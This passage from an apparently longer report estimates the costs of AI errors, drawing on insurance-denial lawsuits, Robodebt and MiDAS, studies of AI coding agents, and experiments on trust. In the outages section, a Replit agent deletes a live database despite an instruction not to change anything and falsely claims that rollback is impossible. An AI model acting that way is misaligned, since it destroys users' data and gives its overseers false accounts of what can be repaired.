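The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In September 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to amend its answer and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. UnitedHealth Group denies the 90% allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. Under that schedule, a trial could begin in about December 2027. These dates may have changed since the September hearing.

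Two other large insurers face similar lawsuits. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a class action on nearly identical facts. Cigna is defending a case about a different system, PxDx. Potter is a critic of the industry, and these claims also remain unproven.

### Why wrong denials are cheap for the insurer

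The formula for a wrong code that brings in extra money, q·L − G, also applies to a wrong denial. In the nursing-facility example, *G* is the $8,000 the insurer keeps at first, and *L* is $8,100, the payment it eventually makes plus the cost of handling an appeal. If wrongly denied patients appeal and win as often as the June 2024 figures suggest, *q* is 17.1%, and the insurer gains an average of about $6,600 per wrong denial. A penalty of nearly $39,000 per lost appeal, almost five times the price of the stay, would cancel that gain.

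Labour savings are small by comparison. If software saves 15 minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour, the insurer saves $37.50 per decision. One additional wrong denial in every 176 decisions would save the same amount. An insurer could therefore conclude that its AI system had paid for itself when most of the savings came from denying treatment it should have covered.

Like a hospital that looks only for missed codes, an insurer that considered only its own costs would look only for wrong approvals. Each one costs the insurer the full $8,000, and nobody appeals it.

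But an insurer can lose money on a wrong denial if the patient gets worse. One of the plaintiffs, Carol Clemens, went home from a nursing facility in January 2024 after UnitedHealth ended her coverage. According to the complaint, she fell three days later and was treated in hospital for a brain bleed. If a wrong denial raised the chance of a $15,000 hospital stay by 20 percentage points, it would cost the insurer $3,000 on average and cut the gain to about $3,600. An insurer that tracks denials and later hospital bills in separate departments may never make that calculation.

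Most of the remaining cost shifts from insurers to patients, who pay for care that the insurers owed. The family of Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old man after whom the case is named, say they paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for a year, or about $144,000 to $168,000 in all. Other plaintiffs report bills of about $10,000 and $67,000. UnitedHealth says it lacks the knowledge to confirm what the Lokkens paid. When a patient goes without care instead, the harm to their health is an extra loss that a refund cannot reverse.

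Patients who win an appeal may still face another denial. Glennette Kell, whose leg was immobilised after surgery, won her first appeal in September 2023, but by then she had received a second denial. She lost a later appeal and paid to stay in the facility. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth routinely issues new denials after losing appeals. UnitedHealth denies this. If a patient has a 90% chance of winning each appeal, the chance of winning three in a row is about 73%. The plaintiffs also cite a hospital executive who said the full process can take two and a half years, and that some patients die before it ends.

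There seem to be no comparable published figures for property and motor insurance. Underpayment may be harder to spot than denial, because a car owner who receives $3,000 for $4,000 of damage may not know the payment is too low. In 2010, the American insurer Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle an investigation by state regulators into Colossus, software that helped it value injury claims after car accidents. The regulators objected to inconsistencies in how the company adjusted and supervised the program. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers for policyholders recommend demanding the data used to train insurers' AI tools, since evidence that software was built to optimise payouts could strengthen a claim of bad faith.

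### Reversal in bulk

When the same faulty method produces thousands of decisions, a court or government can overturn them all at once, without a separate appeal for each. This happened with Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, two automated government systems that followed fixed rules and were not modern AI models.

Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. From 2016, it took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then had no income and claimed benefits for the next six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. The agency asked people to disprove the difference, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and demanded repayment if they could not.

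Tribunals cancelled some of the debts from 2017 onwards. The government did not challenge those rulings in court, so it could continue using the method on everyone else. (The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case similarly allege that the insurer gives in at hearings so that no case reaches a higher level.) In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a later settlement, found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

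| Robodebt | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings promised in the 2015 budget over five years, for a package including the scheme | 1,700 |
| Collected on unlawful debts | about 751 |
| Refunded | about −751 |
| Compensation agreed in 2020 | −112 |
| Further compensation agreed in 2025 | −475 |
| Legal and administrative costs of the 2025 settlement | up to −73.5 |

The collections and refunds cancel out, leaving a loss of up to A$660 million, excluding the cost of running the scheme, handling complaints and holding a royal commission. The refunds can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the government cancelled the debts over the method used to calculate them. Averaging could not show who had been overpaid, but some people probably had been, so the reversal rate here is probably higher than the error rate.

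Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the MiDAS system in October 2013 and for almost two years let it accuse people of fraud without human review. MiDAS sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across weeks, which created the same kind of false discrepancies as Robodebt. It also sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a lack of reply as grounds for finding fraud. Penalties could be four times the disputed amount.

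The state later reviewed the decisions, including those that nobody had appealed, and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. It refunded about $21 million and agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022. Together, these came to almost as much as the roughly $47 million the state had paid for the system, not counting legal costs.

Because the errors were correlated, *q* stayed low for years and then jumped towards one. Even that may not deter an institution if it only has to return the money after a reversal, as with overcoded hospital bills. The UnitedHealth case could also affect many decisions at once. If the court allows a class action and finds that software took the place of doctors, the company could be liable for breaking its promise even where a doctor would have reached the same decision.

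### Rules that require a person

Medicare's rules require a doctor or another suitable health professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial based on medical need. Since 2024, they have also barred these plans from applying stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare. Since January 2025, California has required a qualified professional to make such decisions for the insurers it regulates, and Texas passed a law that year barring automated systems from making denials on their own. Such state laws generally cannot govern Medicare Advantage because federal law takes priority.

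Requiring a person to make the decision does not guarantee that they check the claim properly. According to Potter, the plaintiffs in the Cigna case allege that its system allowed doctors to deny claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. At $150 an hour, a second of a doctor's time costs about four cents. Such a review might satisfy a rule that only requires a person to make the decision, but it would catch almost no errors.

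Michigan's review gives a rough measure of how much human involvement reduces errors. Of 22,589 fraud findings in which a person played some part, 44% were wrong, about half the rate for the software alone. The cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole difference, and a 44% error rate would still be unacceptable in most offices.

A more useful rule would require insurers to report how often their reviewers disagree with the software or with the colleague who referred the case. If reviewers approve almost none of the requests they receive, either the referrals are almost always right or nobody is really checking them, and a random audit could show which. Such figures are increasingly needed outside private insurance too. In January 2026, Medicare began a trial in six states that, according to KFF, uses technologies such as AI to review requests in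 its traditional programme, which had previously required prior authorisation for only a few services.

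## Software: rejected changes, reverts, repairs and outages

A programmer can often undo a faulty change to a program in minutes, while a patient may wait months for an insurer to reverse a wrong denial. Reverts are quick because software teams keep their code under version control, which stores every earlier state of the program. A software team can therefore tolerate an error rate that would be far too high for a law firm, as long as the damage is confined to the code.

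### How a fault comes to light

A developer or an AI agent proposes a change as a *pull request*. Automatic tests run on it, a colleague reviews it, and somebody merges it into the shared code.

| Stage | What reveals the fault | What it usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | An automatic test fails | A few minutes of computing and another attempt |
| Review | A colleague rejects the change or asks for corrections | The reviewer's time and some rework |
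| Revert | Something breaks in the days or weeks after merging | Tracing the cause, undoing the change, doing the job again |
| Later repair | A developer working nearby finds the fault months later | Learning unfamiliar code and fixing whatever depends on it |
| Outage or data loss | The service fails | Emergency work, lost business and sometimes a permanent loss |

If a reviewer or tests catch a fault before the code is merged, it leads only to rework. After merging, the consequences depend mostly on how soon the change is reverted. A revert on the same day usually affects nothing else, but a few months later other code depends on the faulty part and would break if that part were reverted.

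Reverting a change doesn't always undo the damage it caused. If a change deletes customers' records, restoring the old code stops further deletions, but only a backup can bring the records back. If a change exposes a password, someone may have already copied it, and the password stays in the version control history after the revert. Closing a security hole doesn't recover data that an attacker has already taken.

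### Whether AI saves developers time

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial that found AI slowed experienced developers by 19%. The 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Earlier experiments had found gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites one in which developers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster, and three at large companies in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks and less experienced people gained most.

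METR's attempt to repeat the trial had problems. Starting in August 2025, METR had 57 developers do more than 800 tasks with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time by about 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before and by about 4% for the new recruits. Both margins of error include zero.

METR thinks the true gain is larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, which can greatly lower the measured saving. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 tasks out of 100 and makes no difference to the rest, a true saving of 25%. If developers hold back 30 of the 50 tasks where AI helps, the measured saving is about 14%. Some of this probably happened in the first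 trial too. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he kept back important or daunting tasks in case he was assigned to do them without AI. Timing had also become unreliable by the later trial, because developers often did something else while an agent ran.

Company records don't have the problem of missing tasks, but they aren't randomized. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year, and the company came close after ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level after adjusting for company-wide trends. Longer hours explain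 at most a fifth of the gain, and the extra changes were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting up their work.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. He and colleagues also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools. A change that someone writes only because AI made it easy may be worth less than other changes. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly argues that people would have built less without AI, so estimates of how long they would have needed to produce what AI wrote are an upper limit on the time saved.

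### What tests and reviewers catch

Tests are the easiest check to run, but they miss many problems. In a study published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems that uses automatic tests to judge solutions. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The adjustment was needed because they accepted only 68% of the original human solutions, all of which had already gone into the projects.

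Their reasons ranged from poor style to changes that broke other code or did not solve the problem, and only the last two are errors as this report uses the term. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The benchmark is also out of favour. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, which usually means that models have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

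Tests can also reject valid solutions, which OpenAI warns may happen when the tests were written for one particular change. This seems to be the smaller issue on SWE-bench Verified, since there was only one problem out of 27 where METR's maintainers accepted a solution that the tests had rejected.

In real projects, acceptance rates vary widely between coding agents. Of 33,596 proposals in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 65% from Cursor, 59% from Anthropic's Claude Code, 54% from Devin and 43% from GitHub Copilot. A rejection doesn't always mean the agent made an error. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected proposals and found that the agent had clearly failed in 36%. Another 31% were rejected for unrelated reasons, such as someone having already fixed the problem, and the remaining third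 gave too little evidence to judge. If that sample is typical, agents clearly failed in about 10% of all proposals, or at most 20% if every unexplained rejection was their fault.

Rejected work takes the author little effort but uses the reviewer's time. At $150 an hour, 20 minutes spent reviewing a proposal that isn't accepted costs $50. Spread over the accepted changes, this adds about $20 to each at the agents' average acceptance rate and $66 at Copilot's.

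Reviewers' time also ran short at the company that doubled its output. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, automated review soon covered more changes than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company reverted stayed flat, as did later fixes. That is reassuring about quality, but a flat rate on twice as many changes still means twice as many reverts.

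### What happens after merging

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest comparison of reverts. It covers 37,623 proposed changes to public projects from December 2024 to July 2025 and follows the merged ones for 90 days.

| Author of the change | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
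| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ from people's by more than chance would explain. The rates are probably too high, because they also count reverts of somebody else's change to the same file. Kraishan took the file that each change altered most and searched its later history for messages that mention a revert.

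Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, show how much difference this kind of matching can make. They looked for fixes within 30 days that touched the same file as a merged agent change, and found one for 22.9% of changes. People and an AI judge then read the pairs and found that only 4.5% of changes had introduced a fault that the later fix repaired. On that stricter measure, 3.7% of agent changes and 2.3% of human ones needed a fix over the same period, and within the same projects the odds were 1.62 times higher for agents. Half of the fixes came in the first week, and in about 70% of cases the agent that made the mistake also fixed it.

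Longer studies give a mixed picture of upkeep:

- Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many edits. Over the whole period, 12% of edits to them were bug fixes, compared with 17% for human files. People made 83% of the edits to the agents' files.
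- Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents' lines were about as likely as human ones to be changed or removed, but the rate of corrective changes was 49% higher. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

Xia and Miller also found that the extra burden was greater in projects that merged more work without review. When the share of agent-written code in a project rose by ten percentage points, the odds that a commit (a saved change) in the following month was a correction rose by about 8%. Human developers made some of those corrections.

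An earlier study of 807 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, found the same kind of delayed harm. Xia and Miller summarise that the projects sped up temporarily, but their code saw a lasting rise in complexity that eventually slowed them down. Sawada and colleagues report long-term increases of 30% in warnings from code-checking software and 41% in complexity. More complex code takes longer to understand, which slows every later task, and this lost time doesn't show up in any single revert.

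### Why the studies disagree

The agents and the people in these studies did different work, because someone chose which tasks to give the agents, and probably chose small, well-defined ones. That could explain why *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which might stop other programs from working, in 3.5% of agents' patches and 7.4% of people's. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a registered plan for a study that would remove this difference in tasks by having agents attempt repairs that people completed before 2021, starting from the same code. It has no results yet.

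The human and Codex changes also come partly from different projects. Kraishan's human changes come from 810 projects, in which agents proposed 9,750 changes. But the revert rate for Codex is based on 17,756 changes, so at least 8,000 of them come from projects with no human changes to compare. If those projects rarely revert anything, that would lower Codex's revert rate.

Even the choice of unit can produce a gap between AI and human code. Kraishan reports that code from Claude Code needed by far the least follow-up, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, against 5.3 for people. But Claude Code's typical proposal was 495 lines long and a person's was 52. That is roughly two and a half later commits per proposal for each, so most of the apparent advantage comes from Claude Code's proposals being longer.

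Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested such choices by re-running five published designs, including the four above that compare reverts, fixes or edits, as closely as they could on a single set of 2,802 merged changes. They found Xia and Miller's higher rate of corrective changes when a language model judged the purpose of each later change, but a lower rate when they used keywords in the messages instead. Neither result was statistically significant. The differences in follow-up work that Kraishan found between agents disappeared when Rahman and colleagues allowed for differences between projects.

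The results for Devin were especially fragile. If every line counts as independent evidence, developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But lines in the same project tend to change together, and only three of those comparisons still showed a difference after adjusting for this. A single proposal contained 42% of all Devin's lines. Within projects that had both kinds of code, the analysis could have detected a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate, so finding none is weak evidence that the rates were similar. Code from the other agents, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code under nearly every method.

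People still do most of the later work on agents' code, and the data show neither a collapse in quality nor a clear improvement. Both findings hold up fairly well, but they come from public projects and mostly from agents that are more than a year old. A company's private code may have stricter tests, or dependencies that an agent cannot see.

### Outages and lost data

Managers report far more serious trouble than the revert data suggest. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Of these, 81% said AI coding tools had been linked to an incident or outage at their organisation in the previous six months. They also said 35% of AI-generated code goes live before their engineers fully understand it. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging software, and includes no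 named incidents. The incidents reported could range from a brief error to a day offline.

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose product builds applications from plain-language instructions, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, which the agent's messages had described as impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

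In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed for about 13 hours in part of China. Press reports said that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically overly broad access permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Amazon does not seem to have published what the incident cost.

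In both cases the agent acted directly on a live system, so no test or reviewer could catch the mistake before it did damage, and version control was little help. Replit's customer recovered the data from a copy.

People can easily blame AI for outages it did not cause. Hall (2026) notes in *AI code quality* that the October 2025 failure at Amazon's cloud business came from a defect in conventional automation. In November 2026, Microsoft's email service went down for most of a day, and the American aviation regulator grounded every departure for over four hours. Woodruff (2026) recounts Microsoft's explanation in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*. Microsoft said that a fix it shipped in July contained a bug that locked up servers only under a certain kind of load, and that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. The bug went unnoticed for more than three months, which shows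 that faults can survive human review for a long time too.

AI did contribute indirectly to some of that month's outages. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that technical teams were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some of the patches caused failures. The AI's findings may have been correct. The failures came from having to act on so many findings at once, so an AI error rate would not include them.

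### Adding reverts and a rare outage to the formula

In the cost formula, a revert rate can replace the whole product e·(1 − d)·q, the share of outputs that are wrong, escape checking and are later reversed, because researchers counted reverts among changes that had already passed review. Suppose a change takes a developer two hours at $150 an hour, METR's original rate of pay, and AI costs $10 to run. Suppose a revert takes three hours, one to trace and undo the fault and two to redo the job. At Kraishan's human revert rate of 11.5%, work by hand then costs 300 + 0.115 × 450 = $352 per change.

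| Effect of AI on working time | Cost at Codex's revert rate (6.1%) | Cost at Devin's revert rate (14.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer (METR, early 2025) | $394 | $432 |
| 4% shorter (METR, new recruits) | $325 | $363 |
| 18% shorter (METR, returning developers) | $283 | $321 |
| A third shorter (He and colleagues) | $237 | $275 |

The last row assumes that 1.5 times the output means two-thirds of the time per change, and leaves out the extra work for reviewers. The rows combine trials and agents from different settings, so they illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict any team's costs.

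The difference between the best and worst revert rates is worth $38 per change. It determines whether AI saves or loses money only if AI saves very little time. In the 4% row, AI saves $26 at Codex's revert rate and loses $11 at Devin's. If AI cuts the work by a third, about a third of all changes would have to be reverted to cancel the saving. Reverts matter even less if they are rarer than Kraishan's method suggests or if the agent repairs its own mistakes.

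A rare outage matters much more. A company that merges 10,000 AI-written changes a year and saves $77 on each, the saving in the last row at Devin's revert rate, gains about $765,000 a year. One outage costing $5 million, an invented but not outlandish figure, would wipe out six and a half years of that gain. If AI causes one such outage in every 20,000 changes, beyond those human developers would have caused, it adds an average of $250 to the cost of each change, turning the $77 saving into a $173 loss.

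The break-even rate is one extra outage in about 65,000 changes, which is too low for any of the upkeep studies to detect. Kraishan followed about 26,000 merged changes, and most of the projects were not running services that could lose $5 million in an outage. By the rule used earlier for clean audits, a company would need about 196,000 changes in a row without such an outage to be 95% confident that its rate was below break-even. The whole dataset of He and colleagues, including human work, is about that size.

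A team can decide where to look for this risk even though it can't measure it directly. If a reviewer catches 80% of faults, reviewing an ordinary change with a 14.5% chance of a revert is worth about $17, or seven minutes of the reviewer's time. Review saves only the hour of tracing the fault and undoing the change, because somebody has to redo the job either way. For a change with one chance in 10,000 of causing a $5 million loss, review is worth about $400, or more than two and a half hours.

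Teams can often recognise dangerous changes by what they affect, such as stored data, passwords or access permissions. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied changes to the files that set up servers and databases, where such risks are concentrated. Among changes whose authors used an agent without disclosing it, 14.2% broadened somebody's permissions, apparently a higher share than among human changes. A reviewer who has only a few minutes for each change should spend them on the parts that affect data, passwords or permissions. An agent that cannot delete live data without a person's approval needs less supervision.

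## What lost trust costs

A company may still face costs after it restores a database that an AI deleted. Staff who saw the mistake may check the AI's later work more than necessary or stop using it even where it is useful, and the company may lose customers or standing. The loss on reversal, *L*, excludes these costs.

Extra checking and abandonment are costs only when they go beyond what the formula justifies. A team that starts reviewing changes because its agent really is unreliable saves money.

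### Pricing the reaction to an error

In the worked example, an office whose AI gets 1% of its outputs wrong should release them unchecked. Suppose an embarrassing error makes the managers change that policy.

| Policy after the error | Cost per output | Extra cost per year on 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep releasing unchecked | $11.00 | none |
| Check every output | $18.48 | $74,800 |
| Give the work back to employees | $80.00 | $690,000 |

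The extra checking costs $7.48 per output, and abandoning the tool costs about nine times as much.

A single reversal is a poor reason for either change, because a 1% error rate leads to roughly one a week. That error rate means 100 wrong outputs a year, and at the example's rates about 50 of them end in reversal.

Checking every output is worth the cost if the old estimate of the error rate was too low. If 5% of outputs are wrong, checking saves $22.60 per output. A manager who thinks there is more than about a one-in-four chance that the true rate is 5% rather than 1% should check everything until someone has measured the rate, which should not take long. A careful review of 600 outputs that found six errors would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the 2% checking threshold. It would cost $9,000 at $15 per output, or $18,000 if each check took twice as long.

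Lost customers raise the cost of each reversal. If a customer is worth $4,000 in future profit and one in 20 customers leaves after a reversal, the average cost of a reversal rises by $200, which lowers the checking threshold only from 2.0% to 1.8%.

### How people react to a machine's mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the classic evidence that people judge machines more harshly than they judge humans. In five experiments, participants made forecasts, such as how well business-school applicants had gone on to do. They then chose whether a statistical model or a person (usually themselves) would make the forecasts that determined their cash bonus. The model was more accurate in every experiment.

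People who saw both the model and a person make forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of these 741 people saw it do better. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, against $1.38 for the participants' own, so abandoning the model cost about 22% of the bonus.

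Comparing across experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Employees whose work an AI system might replace may therefore be the quickest to give up on it.

Results from recent tests with generative AI are less consistent. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

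| Failures seen | Average bid | Value of a try at that failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The values in the last column hold if the tool keeps failing as often as it did in the demonstration. On that assumption, its value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only six. People therefore reacted too little to the extra errors, though they undervalued the tool throughout. Some may have doubted their own ability to write its instructions. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

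People can also trust an AI system too much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions about science and logic with a language model. In one experiment, the model was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. It then argued for the wrong answer to a fifth question, which participants had already answered correctly with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how often it changed their minds.

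| Model's record on the first four questions | Participants who learned the right answers after each discussion | Participants who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, a consistently wrong model was as persuasive as a consistently right one (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). With feedback, people learned to resist a bad model, but a model's good record made them easier to mislead. Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In their last experiment, where everyone got feedback, participants relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

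The participants in the first three experiments were students, and few real systems are right or wrong every time. Still, the results suggest that people adjust their trust to the errors they find out about. Developers can learn of an error within minutes when a test fails, but a clinic that doesn't hear about errors until an audit a year later may go on trusting a bad system in the meantime.

The few studies of health professionals show no simple pattern in how trust changes. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, trust declined over one series of cases but held fairly steady over another. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* tested software that checks whether a pharmacist has filled a prescription with the right pills. Pharmacists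 lost the most trust when the software wrongly rejected a prescription they had correctly accepted. An automatic checker that raises many false alarms, as the legal citation checkers did, may therefore lose the staff's trust as well as waste their time.

### Whether trust comes back

Trust can recover quickly, at least in experiments. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 294 people simulated financial advice over three rounds. A single error lowered trust sharply, and an explanation restored it, in some cases to above its starting level. People who knew more about finance reacted more strongly to both the error and the explanation. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of social chatbots, trust recovered better when the chatbot corrected its own error than when the correction came from elsewhere. For some users,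 trust still did not fully return to its earlier level.

The cost depends on how long trust takes to recover. In the example, a month of unnecessary checking costs about $6,200, but if the checking becomes a habit that nobody reconsiders, it costs $74,800 every year. Three rounds of simulated advice cannot show which is more likely in an office.

An explanation can also restore trust that the system does not deserve. If staff accept a convincing explanation and stop checking when the true error rate is 5%, it costs the office $22.60 per output. An office should measure the error rate again before relaxing its checks.

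Letting people modify a good tool's output can also keep them from abandoning it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that participants were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The edits may make the outputs less accurate, and an institution can measure any loss by comparing the accuracy of a sample before and after staff edit it.

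### When the blame falls on a colleague

Using AI can damage a person's reputation even if the work contains no errors. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but were not judging the quality of the work. They trusted employees 68% of the time when the employees had not used AI and 24% of the time when they had.

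If supervisors spent $15 checking each report they did not trust, disclosing AI use would raise the average cost of checking from $4.80 to $11.40 per report. Some of that distrust may be reasonable, since AI drafts may well need more checking than human ones. But it also gives employees a reason to hide their use of AI, and an institution cannot route outputs correctly if it does not know which ones came from a model.

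People who receive bad AI-generated work often think less of the colleague who sent it. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed American office workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, 40% believed they had received some in the previous month, and they reported spending an average of 1 hour 51 minutes on each instance. About half thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable, 42% thought them less trustworthy, and nearly a third were less inclined to work with them again.

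The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month, based on the time and salaries that respondents reported (Fortune, 2025). BetterUp's article calls this a cost per employee, but its infographic, *The hidden cost of workslop*, applies it only to affected employees. The infographic's description fits the published total of about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000, because $186 a month for 40% of the staff comes to $8.9 million a year. Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $74 a month.

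Even that probably overstates the net loss. BetterUp says each instance took about 20 minutes longer to deal with than the sender would have needed to do the work. If the sender saved the time the work would have taken, the company lost only about 20 of the 111 minutes, or roughly $34 of the $186, plus whatever time the sender spent on the AI draft.

The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents had to guess which work came from AI, BetterUp's pages give two sample sizes (1,004 and 1,150), and the company sells a remedy. Like the surveys of time lost to correction, the dollar figure measures time, so it leaves out the damage to relationships. The researchers continued the work in 2026 and, according to Business Report's *The rise of ‘workslop’*, found consequences beyond lost productivity. *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (Herrera, 2026) describes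 a *Harvard Business Review* article from the same year that links poor AI output to lost trust, rework and worse decisions.

Some managers have responded by banning the tool. Tangermann mentions the chief executive of a technology recruiting company who forbade staff to use AI for internal messages after receiving too many generated ones. The company loses little if staff can write these messages quickly themselves, but it would lose far more by extending the ban to work that AI does well.

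### Ford's return to experienced engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had added 350 experienced engineers to its quality work over the previous three years. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Charles Poon, a vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought giving its design requirements to AI would produce a high-quality car. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) reports Poon's explanation that experienced staff had left before passing their knowledge on to the systems.

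There is little evidence that Ford was rehiring people whom AI had replaced, though many headlines described it that way. TTNews reports that many of the 350 were former employees. Ford described them as "internal promotions or new talent" in a statement printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Neither account shows how many had lost a job to automation.

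Ford also kept using the technology. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that 33 plants use an AI system with more than 1,000 cameras to inspect cars on the assembly line. The engineers it hired lead design reviews, train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools. In terms of the cost formula, Ford spent more on checking and prevention because its automated systems were worse than it had assumed.

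That spending looks small beside the losses. Assuming each engineer costs $200,000 a year, the 350 cost $70 million a year. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, so a 1.5% drop in recall costs would cover the engineers. Jim Farley, the chief executive, says falling warranty and recall costs have saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

It is unknown how much either figure has to do with AI. Ford also put its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams under one leader in 2023, which could explain part of the improvement. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 quality survey, but it covers only the first three months of ownership. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States.

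### Whether anyone can price trust

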